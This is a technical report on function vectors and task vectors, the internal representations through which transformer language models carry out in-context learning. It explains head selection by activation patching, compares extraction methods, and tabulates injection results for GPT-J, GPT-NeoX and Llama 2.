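# Function vectors and related mechanisms of in-context learning in transformer language models

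## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the prompt "arrive: depart, small: big, common:", a capable model continues with "rare", although the prompt contains neither that word nor any mention of opposites. The model must infer from two word pairs that the relation is one of opposites, then apply that relation to a new word. Function vectors, which researchers first described in 2023, are internal vectors that represent the inferred relation. When researchers extract such a vector from one run of the model and add it to another, the model often produces opposites with no examples in its prompt.

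Each pair in the prompt is a demonstration, and the last word is the query. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query. In work on function vectors, in-context learning nearly always means learning a task from a handful of demonstrations. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for the fact that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones, and measures it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

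### Tokens, layers and attention heads

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, like GPT-3 and most language models since. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), look up a vector for each token, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In the example, the final position is the colon after "common", so the answer "rare" must be recoverable from the vector at that colon after the last layer.

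*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the middle of the model in terms that later work adopted. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added at that position. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it by adding its negative.

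Attention heads do the only work that crosses from one position to another. At each position a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (This "query" has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt.) The head takes the dot product of the query vector at position i with the key vectors at i and all earlier positions, and a softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors with those weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the average back to the full width of the stream. In symbols, the head adds

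W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

to position i, where xⱼ is the stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head puts on it, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. Queries and keys settle where the head reads; values and the output projection settle what it carries over. A head at the final colon of the example might put most of its weight on "depart" and "big", and bring across something about how those words relate to the ones before them.

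A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the heads in each layer and processes each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its width, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back to the original width. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the small models they analysed, and reported much less success in understanding MLPs.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer at the last token as

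hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ₋₁ is the residual stream that layer l receives, mₗ is the vector that the layer's MLP adds, aₗⱼ is the vector that its jth attention head adds after the output projection, and hₗ is the stream that the next layer receives. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters used throughout this literature, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so its heads add 448 vectors to the stream at every position. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers of 64 heads, so its heads add 5,120.

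Because the terms add, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution, average it over many prompts, or replace it. An MLP takes input from only one position, so any information about the demonstrations in the stream at the final colon must have arrived through attention heads. Todd and colleagues therefore look for the task in those heads.

### Intervening on a run, and decoding it

A vector may differ from task to task without affecting the model's answer. Most of the evidence about function vectors therefore comes from experiments that change something inside the model and record the effect on its output.

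Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the corresponding value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with factual recall. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", one runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an internal value, substitutes it into the Colosseum run, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of prompts determines what the result can show. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model handles the prompt's language, and patching cannot detect a component that treats both prompts alike.

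The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a value from an intact prompt into a spoiled one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas copying from the spoiled prompt into the intact one tests whether the original value was necessary. These tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one repairs the output, but spoiling one changes nothing. If both heads are needed, the results are reversed. In work on function vectors, the spoiled prompt usually has shuffled labels, so the demonstrations keep their inputs and outputs but pair them incorrectly and no longer show the task.

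Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. If performance collapses, the behaviour depends on the component. A small drop is harder to interpret, because some models contain backup heads that become active when another head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. In such cases ablation understates what the original head does, though in their view the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice.

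Injection adds a vector to the residual stream while the model processes a different prompt. If adding a vector from antonym prompts changes the model's answer to a bare "simple:" into "complex", then that vector, together with the rest of the model, is enough to produce the behaviour. Injection does not show whether the model depends on the same vector when it has real demonstrations, which only ablation can test. It also does not show where the computation happens, because a value from a middle layer already contains the results of every layer below it.

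Researchers also try to decode internal vectors directly. The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix, which normally acts on the last layer's stream, applies it to a vector from a middle layer, and lists the vocabulary words with the highest scores. This can work only to the extent that the layers share a coordinate system, which is plausible because each layer only adds to the stream. In GPT-2, the logit lens often produces a sensible guess at the next word by the middle layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that its output is hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because the representation of a feature drifts between layers. A vector that decodes to nonsense may therefore still carry information that the model uses.

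### Explanations of in-context learning before late 2023

One explanation was copying. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser form of these heads might account for the majority of in-context learning in large models. This form matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as correlational for large models with MLPs. The looser form matters because literal copying can complete a repeated phrase but cannot produce "rare" from a prompt that does not contain the word.

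Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the training data instead. Documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model that predicts them well has to infer what kind of document it is in the middle of. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same kind of inference picks out the pattern of name and nationality, and "Marie Curie was" leads to "Polish". Formally, the prediction is an average over latent concepts:

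p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As demonstrations accumulate, p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept they share, and the average approaches the prediction under that concept alone.

However, prompts do not look like training documents, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds in the limit of many examples, provided that each example's evidence about the concept outweighs the error from these unnatural transitions. Their proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states) and that the language model fits this distribution exactly. In their experiments on a small synthetic dataset, LSTMs, an older recurrent design without a transformer's attention heads, also learned in context.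 The theory therefore describes what a good predictor computes, but not which parts of a network compute it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to large models and to steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal states.

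Other researchers likened in-context learning to training. In their usual test case, a hidden linear rule generates the demonstrations, which are pairs (x, y). Ordinary gradient descent would recover the rule by correcting a set of coefficients in small steps. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how self-attention layers can be constructed to carry out such steps in a single pass without changing the model's weights, and offers evidence that transformers trained on simple regression tasks learn this construction. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a model that also rescales its steps to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the method is a second-order one rather than gradient descent, meaning that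 it also uses the curvature of the error.

Much of this may not carry over to language. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) notes that the regression studies mostly train models from scratch and assume a known parameter space in which gradient descent operates. Nobody had identified such a space for a language model that produces antonyms. The paper does cite one attempt, by Damai Dai and others in 2022, to link in-context learning to gradient descent in language models on classification tasks.

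The results of *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) are hard to reconcile with any account on which the model learns the input-label mapping from its demonstrations. The study tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations and two methods of scoring an answer. When the correct labels in the demonstrations were replaced with labels drawn at random from the same set, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with average drops of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. GPT-J was a partial exception, losing nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered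 performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

The results of Min and colleagues suggest that demonstrations mostly point a model towards a task it can already do, which fits the Bayesian account better than the regression one. But it is easier to guess between "positive" and "negative" than to guess an antonym. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on six open-ended tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, and counted only the queries that it answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations. With shuffled labels it still answered 39.1% of those correctly, against 5.5% with no demonstrations. Mismatched pairs therefore help, presumably by showing what sort of word to produce, but correct pairing matters far more on tasks of this kind than it did in Min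 and colleagues' experiments.

### The claim of October 2023

None of these accounts identified where a large language model holds the inferred task, or established that it holds the task as a separate object. In October 2023, two groups independently claimed that it does. Their preprints appeared on the same day, according to the project page for *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024).

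Todd and colleagues reported that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task to the last token. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on the task, and injecting it into a zero-shot prompt often makes the model do the task. They tested this on more than 40 tasks, in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They interpret the vector as triggering a procedure that the rest of the model executes, rather than performing the task itself.

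Hendel and colleagues framed the matter in terms of learning theory. Let S be the demonstrations, x the query and T the model. In principle the output T([S, x]) could depend on S and x in any way whatever, for example through a search for the demonstration most similar to the query. They proposed that it has the form

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

in which the earlier layers (A) compress the demonstrations into one vector and the later layers (f) apply the rule that this vector specifies to x, without going back to S. Their vector, which they call a task vector, is the whole residual-stream state at the last token. When they forced models to work in this two-stage way on 18 simple tasks, the models kept around 80 to 90% of their usual in-context accuracy, against 10 to 20% for runs with no demonstrations.

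The term "task vector" has two meanings. Gabriel Ilharco and others used it earlier for the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before. Adding that difference to a model's weights changes the model. Hendel and colleagues, who acknowledge in a footnote that they are overloading the term, use it for activations, which arise while a model processes a prompt and don't change its weights.

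## Finding the attention heads and building the vector

Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder vector than their final one. They ran GPT-J on antonym prompts, averaged the whole residual stream at the last token in layer 12, and added that average at the same place in zero-shot prompts. GPT-J then gave the correct antonym for 24.3% of new words. The average therefore contains information that specifies the task, but it also contains everything else in the stream at that position, much of which may have nothing to do with antonyms. They next looked for the attention heads that supply the task information.

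### Scoring one head at a time

To find the attention heads, Todd and colleagues assembled a set Pₜ of 100 prompts for each task t. Each prompt has ten demonstrations in a question-and-answer layout, and its last token is a colon. They kept only prompts for which the model ranks the correct answer highest, since a model that fails on a prompt may not have represented the task.

They record what each head adds to the stream at the last token, and average it over the set:

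āₗⱼ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) · Σₚ aₗⱼ(p)

Here aₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer l on prompt p. The prompts have different demonstrations and queries, so averaging over them dilutes anything the head adds about one particular word and leaves its typical output on antonym prompts. The average can still include components irrelevant to the task, such as a constant that the head adds to every prompt in this layout.

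The next step uses shuffled-label prompts, 25 per task, again with ten demonstrations. The model runs on such a prompt p̃ once without interference. It then runs again with a single change: the head's own output at the last token gives way to its average from the intact prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer y:

CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

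where f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y after p̃. The name comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's influence on an outcome passes through some intermediate variable. In this case the cause is the set of demonstrations, the outcome is the answer, and the intermediate variable is one head.

Averaging over the shuffled prompts of each task, and then over the set of tasks T, gives the average indirect effect (AIE):

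AIE(aₗⱼ) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) · Σₚ̃ CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃)

For GPT-J the set T has 18 tasks. With 448 heads and 25 prompts per task, the search takes 201,600 patched runs. The heads with the highest AIE form a set A, and the function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

vₜ = Σ āₗⱼ(t), over the heads in A

The set A is the same for every task. GPT-J's antonym and French vectors both sum the average outputs of the same ten heads, and differ only because those averages differ between antonym prompts and translation prompts. The AIE determines which heads are in A, but every head in A has equal weight in the sum.

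During the search, a head's average replaces its current output. When researchers later use the function vector, they add the sum of the averages to the heads' existing outputs, at a single layer even though the heads belong to several. Todd and colleagues justify using one layer by pointing out that all layers share the residual stream, and they cite earlier evidence that swapping adjacent layers changes little. They also tried adding each head's average at its own layer in GPT-J, which worked about as well across six tasks. On zero-shot prompts, it was worse for English-French translation and better for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense.

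### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, and a three-dimensional residual stream, and the only task is antonyms. All figures in this example are invented.

On two intact prompts, head A outputs (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0), so its average is (2, 0, 1). Averaging the same way gives (0, 4, 0) for head B and (1, −1, 0) for head C.

Shuffling the labels gives two spoiled prompts, one with the query "common" and one with "simple". Without interference the model gives "rare" a probability of 0.10 on the first and "complex" a probability of 0.20 on the second. Patching in one average at a time gives these results:

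| Head patched | "rare" (0.10 before) | "complex" (0.20 before) | Gains | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.01, 0.03 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.05 |

The ranking is A, C, B. If the researcher keeps the top two heads, the function vector is (2, 0, 1) + (1, −1, 0) = (3, −1, 1). Head B is left out even though it has the largest average output, because putting that output into a spoiled prompt hardly changes the answer. With more tasks, the researcher would rank the heads by their AIE averaged over all tasks, then compute a separate sum for each task.

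### The heads in GPT-J and in larger models

In GPT-J, the head with the highest AIE scores about 0.053. Patching it in raises the probability of the correct answer by about five percentage points on average, which is far from restoring the task. The top ten heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, though one is in layer 24 of 28. Todd and colleagues found that the heads with larger effects were fairly consistent across tasks, which is their main reason for using the same set of heads for every task.

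At the last token, these ten heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations. In an antonym prompt, they attend much more to "cold" and "slow" than to "hot" and "fast". Attention weights show only where a head reads, not what information it gets there. Earlier layers may already have added information about "hot" to the residual stream at "cold", so a head that attends only to outputs may still pick up the relation between the two words.

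For larger models Todd and colleagues kept more heads, roughly in proportion to the total:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Heads kept | Share kept | Highest AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 28 × 16 | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 0.053 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.047 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | not stated |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 44 × 64 | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | not stated |
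| Llama 2 (70B) | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.037 |

In most of these models, the high-scoring heads cluster around the middle layers. In GPT-NeoX they are somewhat earlier, between layers 10 and 20 of 44. The highest AIE is slightly lower in larger models, perhaps because the effect is spread across more heads.

The procedure ranks the heads but sets no threshold between those that carry the task and those that don't, so a model's "function vector heads" are the top-ranked heads down to a cutoff that researchers choose. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built vectors from different numbers of heads and injected them into zero-shot prompts for 18 tasks. For most tasks, the gains in accuracy began to level off at around ten heads, though on some tasks accuracy kept rising with more. They scaled the number up for the other models. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), a later study of how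 demonstrations contribute to the vector, also sets the number empirically and uses more heads for larger models.

### Task vectors: keeping the whole state

Hendel and colleagues built their task vector without looking for heads. They used the state at the final arrow of a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They took this state after some layer L, the boundary between inferring the rule and applying it.

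An ordinary prompt cannot test this division, because the final arrow can attend to the query in the early layers and to the demonstrations in the late ones. Hendel and colleagues kept the real query out of the vector by putting a dummy query such as "Plum" after the demonstrations and saving the state at the arrow that follows it. They also tried blocking attention to the query, but this performed poorly. They kept the demonstrations out of the later layers by running the model on only the real query and an arrow, and overwriting the arrow's state at layer L with the saved one.

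Adding a function vector shifts the existing state, whereas overwriting deletes whatever the arrow's position has gathered about "Corn" by layer L. The remaining layers then have to fetch the query again from its own position. Hendel and colleagues note that the final token in this run need not be an arrow, since the patch replaces its state anyway.

The only free setting is the layer L, which Hendel and colleagues chose by measuring accuracy at each layer on a development set. They did this for LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters), GPT-J, and Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all seven models, although they range from 28 to 60 layers.

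The 18 tasks cover letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, always with an answer one token long. The high average across these tasks conceals a good deal of variation. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

| Task | Query alone | With task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Present tense to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
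| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

On the first two tasks the model does slightly better with the vector than with the demonstrations. Other models lose much more on some tasks. Pythia 2.8B falls from 76% to 26% on English-to-Spanish translation, and GPT-J falls from 100% to 46% on converting capital letters to lower case.

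Since the saved state comes from a prompt that ends in "Plum", it might encode as much information about plums as about the task. To check this, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and a two-dimensional projection showed a separate cluster for each task.

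They also tested whether the later layers use the demonstrations when they are available. They gave the model a full prompt for one task and overwrote the state at the final arrow with a vector from another task. With demonstrations for the next letter and a vector for the capital letter, the model gave the capital 77% of the time. With demonstrations for the last item of a list and a vector for the first, it gave the first item 78% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Since the model usually followed the vector even though the demonstrations were available, the later layers must rely mainly on the state at the last token. The demonstrations may still have some direct influence, since the model followed the vector less often in the first two cases.

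Finding a task vector takes much less compute than finding a function vector, because it requires a search over a few dozen layers instead of hundreds or thousands of heads. But the search doesn't show which components supplied the task information.

### Vectors from one prompt, several positions or several layers

Averaging over 100 prompts gives a vector for a task, but it cannot show how a particular prompt produces its own version of that vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* therefore computes a function vector for each prompt. It still selects the heads using averages and shuffled prompts, but then sums their outputs on a single prompt p, Σ aₗⱼ(p). A researcher can trace this vector back to individual demonstrations. The vector also includes any information the heads add about the prompt's query, which averaging over many prompts would dilute.

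*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracts function vectors at several token positions in a prompt to find out when a transferable representation forms. It selects the heads separately for each task and token position, and searches each time for the layer at which injection works best. A head that matters at the final colon may not matter three tokens earlier, so reusing the heads from the colon could make a representation look absent when other heads carry it.

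Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, collect the attention output of each of the first L layers at the last separator token, such as the arrow. They call these L vectors together a state vector. In the new run, each vector replaces the attention output of its own layer at the last separator, so attention in those layers gives that token only what the stored vectors contain.

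The reasoning behind the state vector comes from the comparison between in-context learning and gradient descent. If one drops the softmax and the scaling factor from the attention formula, the output at the last token becomes

a ≈ (W₀ + Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ) ⊗ (W_K x′ᵢ)) · q

where q is the last token's query vector, x′ᵢ is the stream at the ith token of the demonstrations, W₀ collects the terms that come from the query text alone, and ⊗ is the outer product, which makes a matrix from two vectors. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of outer products to the starting weights, each made from an error and an input. On this reading every demonstration acts as a training step, and the stored attention outputs resemble trained parameters. The resemblance is loose, however. Real attention includes the softmax, which makes tokens compete for weight, and the value vectors W_V x′ᵢ take the place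 of error terms without any loss function that would define an error.

The analogy did suggest some refinements. Li and colleagues take a state vector at the separator in each demonstration and average these vectors, as practitioners sometimes average the weights of several trained models. They also treat the difference between successive state vectors as the contribution of one demonstration, smooth these differences with the momentum rule from gradient-descent training, and add the result to the average. When there are too many examples for one prompt, they compress groups of demonstrations into separate vectors and combine those. They report that averaging alone improved mean zero-shot accuracy across six datasets by 10.2% on Llama 2 7B and 5.9% on GPT-J. When the prompt also held demonstrations, the averaged vector did worse than ordinary in-context learning on some datasets, which Li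 and colleagues attribute to leftover information about the other queries.

### Learned weights over all heads

The sum in a function vector gives ten heads a weight of one and 438 heads a weight of zero. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object that heads are likely to contribute to different degrees, and that a small subset can leave out many minor contributions. Their learnable task vector includes every head and fits the weights. For each layer l they compute

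vₗ = Σⱼ ωₗⱼ · āₗⱼ(t)

and add vₗ to the output of that same layer, so the model receives one vector per layer. For GPT-J this means 448 weights ωₗⱼ per task. Gradient descent adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct answer on shuffled-label prompts, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Training used 10,000 samples per task and around 120,000 steps, so the method needs far more data than the AIE search.

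Saglam and colleagues compared five kinds of vector in GPT-J on 15 tasks. One was the in-context vector of Sheng Liu and others, which takes the main direction of difference between layer activations and supplies a separate vector for each layer. The table shows unweighted means of the zero-shot accuracies from Saglam's group, which cover all queries, including those that GPT-J gets wrong when given demonstrations.

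| Vector | Contents | How it enters the model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.2% |
| Function vector | Sum of ten heads' averages | Added at one layer | 24.5% |
| State vector, averaged | Attention outputs of the first L layers | Replaces attention outputs in those layers | 25.2% |
| Task vector | Whole state at layer L | Replaces the state at one layer | 26.3% |
| In-context vector | Main direction of difference in activations | Added at each layer | 31.1% |
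| Learnable task vector | Weighted sum of all heads' averages | Added at each layer | 41.2% |

In Saglam and colleagues' comparison, the function vector, state vector and task vector perform about equally well, although they are constructed quite differently. The results show little sign of the advantage that Li and colleagues reported for their averaged state vector. On the six datasets from Li and colleagues' main comparison, Saglam and colleagues' figures average 28.8% for the state vector and 32.0% for the task vector. Scores also vary a lot between studies. For GPT-J's task vector on antonyms, Hendel and colleagues measured 68%, while Saglam and colleagues measured 29.6% using different word pairs and a different prompt layout. Comparisons between methods are therefore only informative within one study.

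The learnable task vector came first in 14 of the 15 zero-shot tests, all except extracting place names from sentences. Intervening at every layer probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because Todd and colleagues gained nothing overall from spreading their ten heads' averages across layers. The remaining explanations are the wider choice of heads and the training.

The training makes the result harder to interpret. In an ordinary run, every head's output enters the stream with a weight of one, but the learned weights range from about −3 to 3, so the vector subtracts some heads' outputs and triples others. This fits poorly with Saglam and colleagues' description of the learned weights as an approximation to those the model implicitly uses. The weights start as random draws from a standard normal distribution, which nearly all fall within that range, and the researchers used no penalty to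 shrink unimportant ones. Many may therefore have stayed near their starting values, which could be why Saglam and colleagues found no meaningful pattern in them. Their method shows how well some combination of head outputs can induce a task, which is useful for steering a model, but it is weak evidence about which heads the model uses when it reads demonstrations.

### Choices that alter the ranking

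The AIE measures how much patching a head restores the correct answer after the prompt's labels are shuffled. Shuffling breaks only the pairing of inputs with outputs, so a head that conveys "the answer is a French word" behaves much the same on the intact and shuffled prompts. Patching it changes little, and its AIE stays low even if the model depends on it. Such heads would score higher with a zero-shot baseline. Shuffling also leaves less to recover on tasks where a model can answer correctly despite wrong labels, as Min and colleagues found with sentiment and similar classification tasks, so those tasks contribute little to the average.

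Saglam and colleagues consider shuffling unsuitable for numerical tasks. They used small models trained from scratch to infer a function from pairs of numbers. To disrupt in-context learning, they instead used prompts longer than any the models had seen in training. Under those conditions, function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions but did not transfer to the other function classes.

The choice of tasks matters because the AIE is averaged over them. A head that raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.36 on one of the 18 tasks used for GPT-J, and did nothing on the others, would score only 0.02. Todd and colleagues computed the AIE on abstractive tasks, in which the answer does not appear in the prompt, and used the resulting heads for extractive tasks too, such as picking the fruit from a list of animals. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025)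 uses the same score but averages it over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) applies the procedure in GPT-2 to a single task, naming a word's part of speech. Choosing heads separately for each task, as *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* does, finds task-specific heads that a broad average would hide, but it doesn't show that one small set of heads serves many tasks, which was the striking part of the original result.

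Todd and colleagues also filtered their data. They left out tasks on which the model, given ten demonstrations, does no better than always giving the most common answer. They averaged head outputs only over prompts that the model answers correctly, and in most experiments they tested the vectors only on queries that the model can answer with demonstrations. Removing the filter on test queries lowered GPT-J's results slightly on a few tasks and barely changed the rest. Even in this check, they still chose the heads using tasks and prompts where in-context learning succeeds, so their selection gives little information about what the same heads do when the model fails.

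One can also rank heads without patching. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by the size of the difference between each head's average output on a task's prompts and its expected output on a general corpus. The vector is the sum of these differences for the top heads. In the invented example, if head B also added (0, 4, 0) to ordinary text, its difference would be zero and it would not rank high. Across different sets of prompts, seven to ten of the ten selected heads were the same. The method doesn't require shuffled prompts or correct answers. However, a head may behave unusually on few-shot prompts without affecting the answer, and only an intervention can rule that out. Later work on concept vectors also selects heads without patching, based on how similarly each head represents a relation across prompt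 formats.

Because the AIE search changes one head at a time, it can miss heads that work only in combination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the correct answer has a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt. Patching head D raises it to 0.11, patching head E leaves it at 0.10, and patching both raises it to 0.60. Both heads would rank near the bottom despite their large combined effect. GPT-J's 448 heads form 100,128 pairs, so testing every pair on the same prompts would take about 45 million runs, and testing all larger groups would be infeasible. Learning a weight for each head partly avoids this problem, since gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once and can increase the weights of heads that work together.

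The search can miss backup heads for a different reason. A backup head is nearly inactive on intact prompts, which are the prompts used to compute its average output. Patching that average into a shuffled prompt restores nothing, so the head gets a low score even though it could perform the task if the main head were removed. Redundant heads that are active at the same time all score well, because each can restore the correct answer alone. The function vector therefore includes all of their outputs, even if one would have been enough.

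## Inserting the vector into prompts without examples

Patching one head at a time changes a model's answers only a little. Stronger evidence for function vectors comes from adding the heads' summed outputs to a prompt that contains no demonstrations.

### The injection test

Todd and colleagues give the model a bare query in their question-and-answer layout, such as "Q: simple" with "A:" on the next line. At one layer l, they add the function vector to the residual stream at the final colon:

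h′ₗ = hₗ + vₜ

The remaining layers then run as usual. For their main results, they added the vector about a third of the way up the model, which worked well in practice: at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Adding the same vector in late layers has almost no effect. They did not rescale the vector before adding it.

An answer counts as correct if the model's most probable next token is the first token of the expected answer. GPT-J can therefore get credit for "Pretoria" by producing only "Pret". The rule can also reject valid answers when a query has more than one. For "advertisement", the dataset expects "publicité", but the injected vector also made GPT-J more likely to begin "annonce", another valid translation that would be marked wrong.

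The main figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so a score of 57.5% means that the vector recovers 57.5% of those correct answers. If a model answered 80 of 100 queries correctly with demonstrations, that score would correspond to 46 correct answers among those 80, and the other 20 queries would not count.

### Results from 2023

The table shows Todd and colleagues' averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

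| Model | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The zero-shot baselines are low because nothing in a prompt like "Q: Sunday, A:" indicates which task to do, and GPT-J usually repeats the query. The gain from inserting the vector measures how well the vector specifies a task that the model can already carry out.

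The vector works better on shuffled-label prompts than on zero-shot prompts, because the shuffled examples still show the layout and the kind of word to produce. GPT-J's average residual stream, the cruder vector that Todd and colleagues tried first, also does well with shuffled labels, reaching 79.5% accuracy compared with only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. Selecting the right heads therefore matters most when the prompt has no examples.

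Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In another of Todd and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the vector ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capital cities. They also tested 34 other tasks, including naming the next item in a sequence and picking the one fruit from a list of animals. With the vector, GPT-J averaged 46.1% on these tasks zero-shot and 80.4% with shuffled labels, while Llama 2 70B averaged 74.2% and 93.0%. On a few tasks, such as synonyms, the vector had little effect in GPT-J.

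### Other layouts and ordinary sentences

To test whether vectors from question-and-answer prompts work in other layouts, Todd and colleagues injected GPT-J's vectors into prompts with 20 other templates, which used labels such as "input" and "output", "x" and "f(x)", or a plain arrow. The vectors raised average accuracy over the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts, and from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled labels. They describe this as similar to performance in the original layout, but the averages are about 18 and 15 points lower. Accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points in the zero-shot case, so the vector's effect depends partly on the template.

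They also inserted query words into ordinary sentences and let GPT-J continue them. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated, and counted a success if the correct answer appeared within five tokens. Without the vector, GPT-J succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases for any combination in the table, and usually in fewer than 4%. With the prompt "The word 'x', means", adding the vector raised the success rate for antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

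| Sentence | Antonym | French | Past tense | Plural | Capitalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 82.9% | 94.3% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 36.0% | 76.1% |
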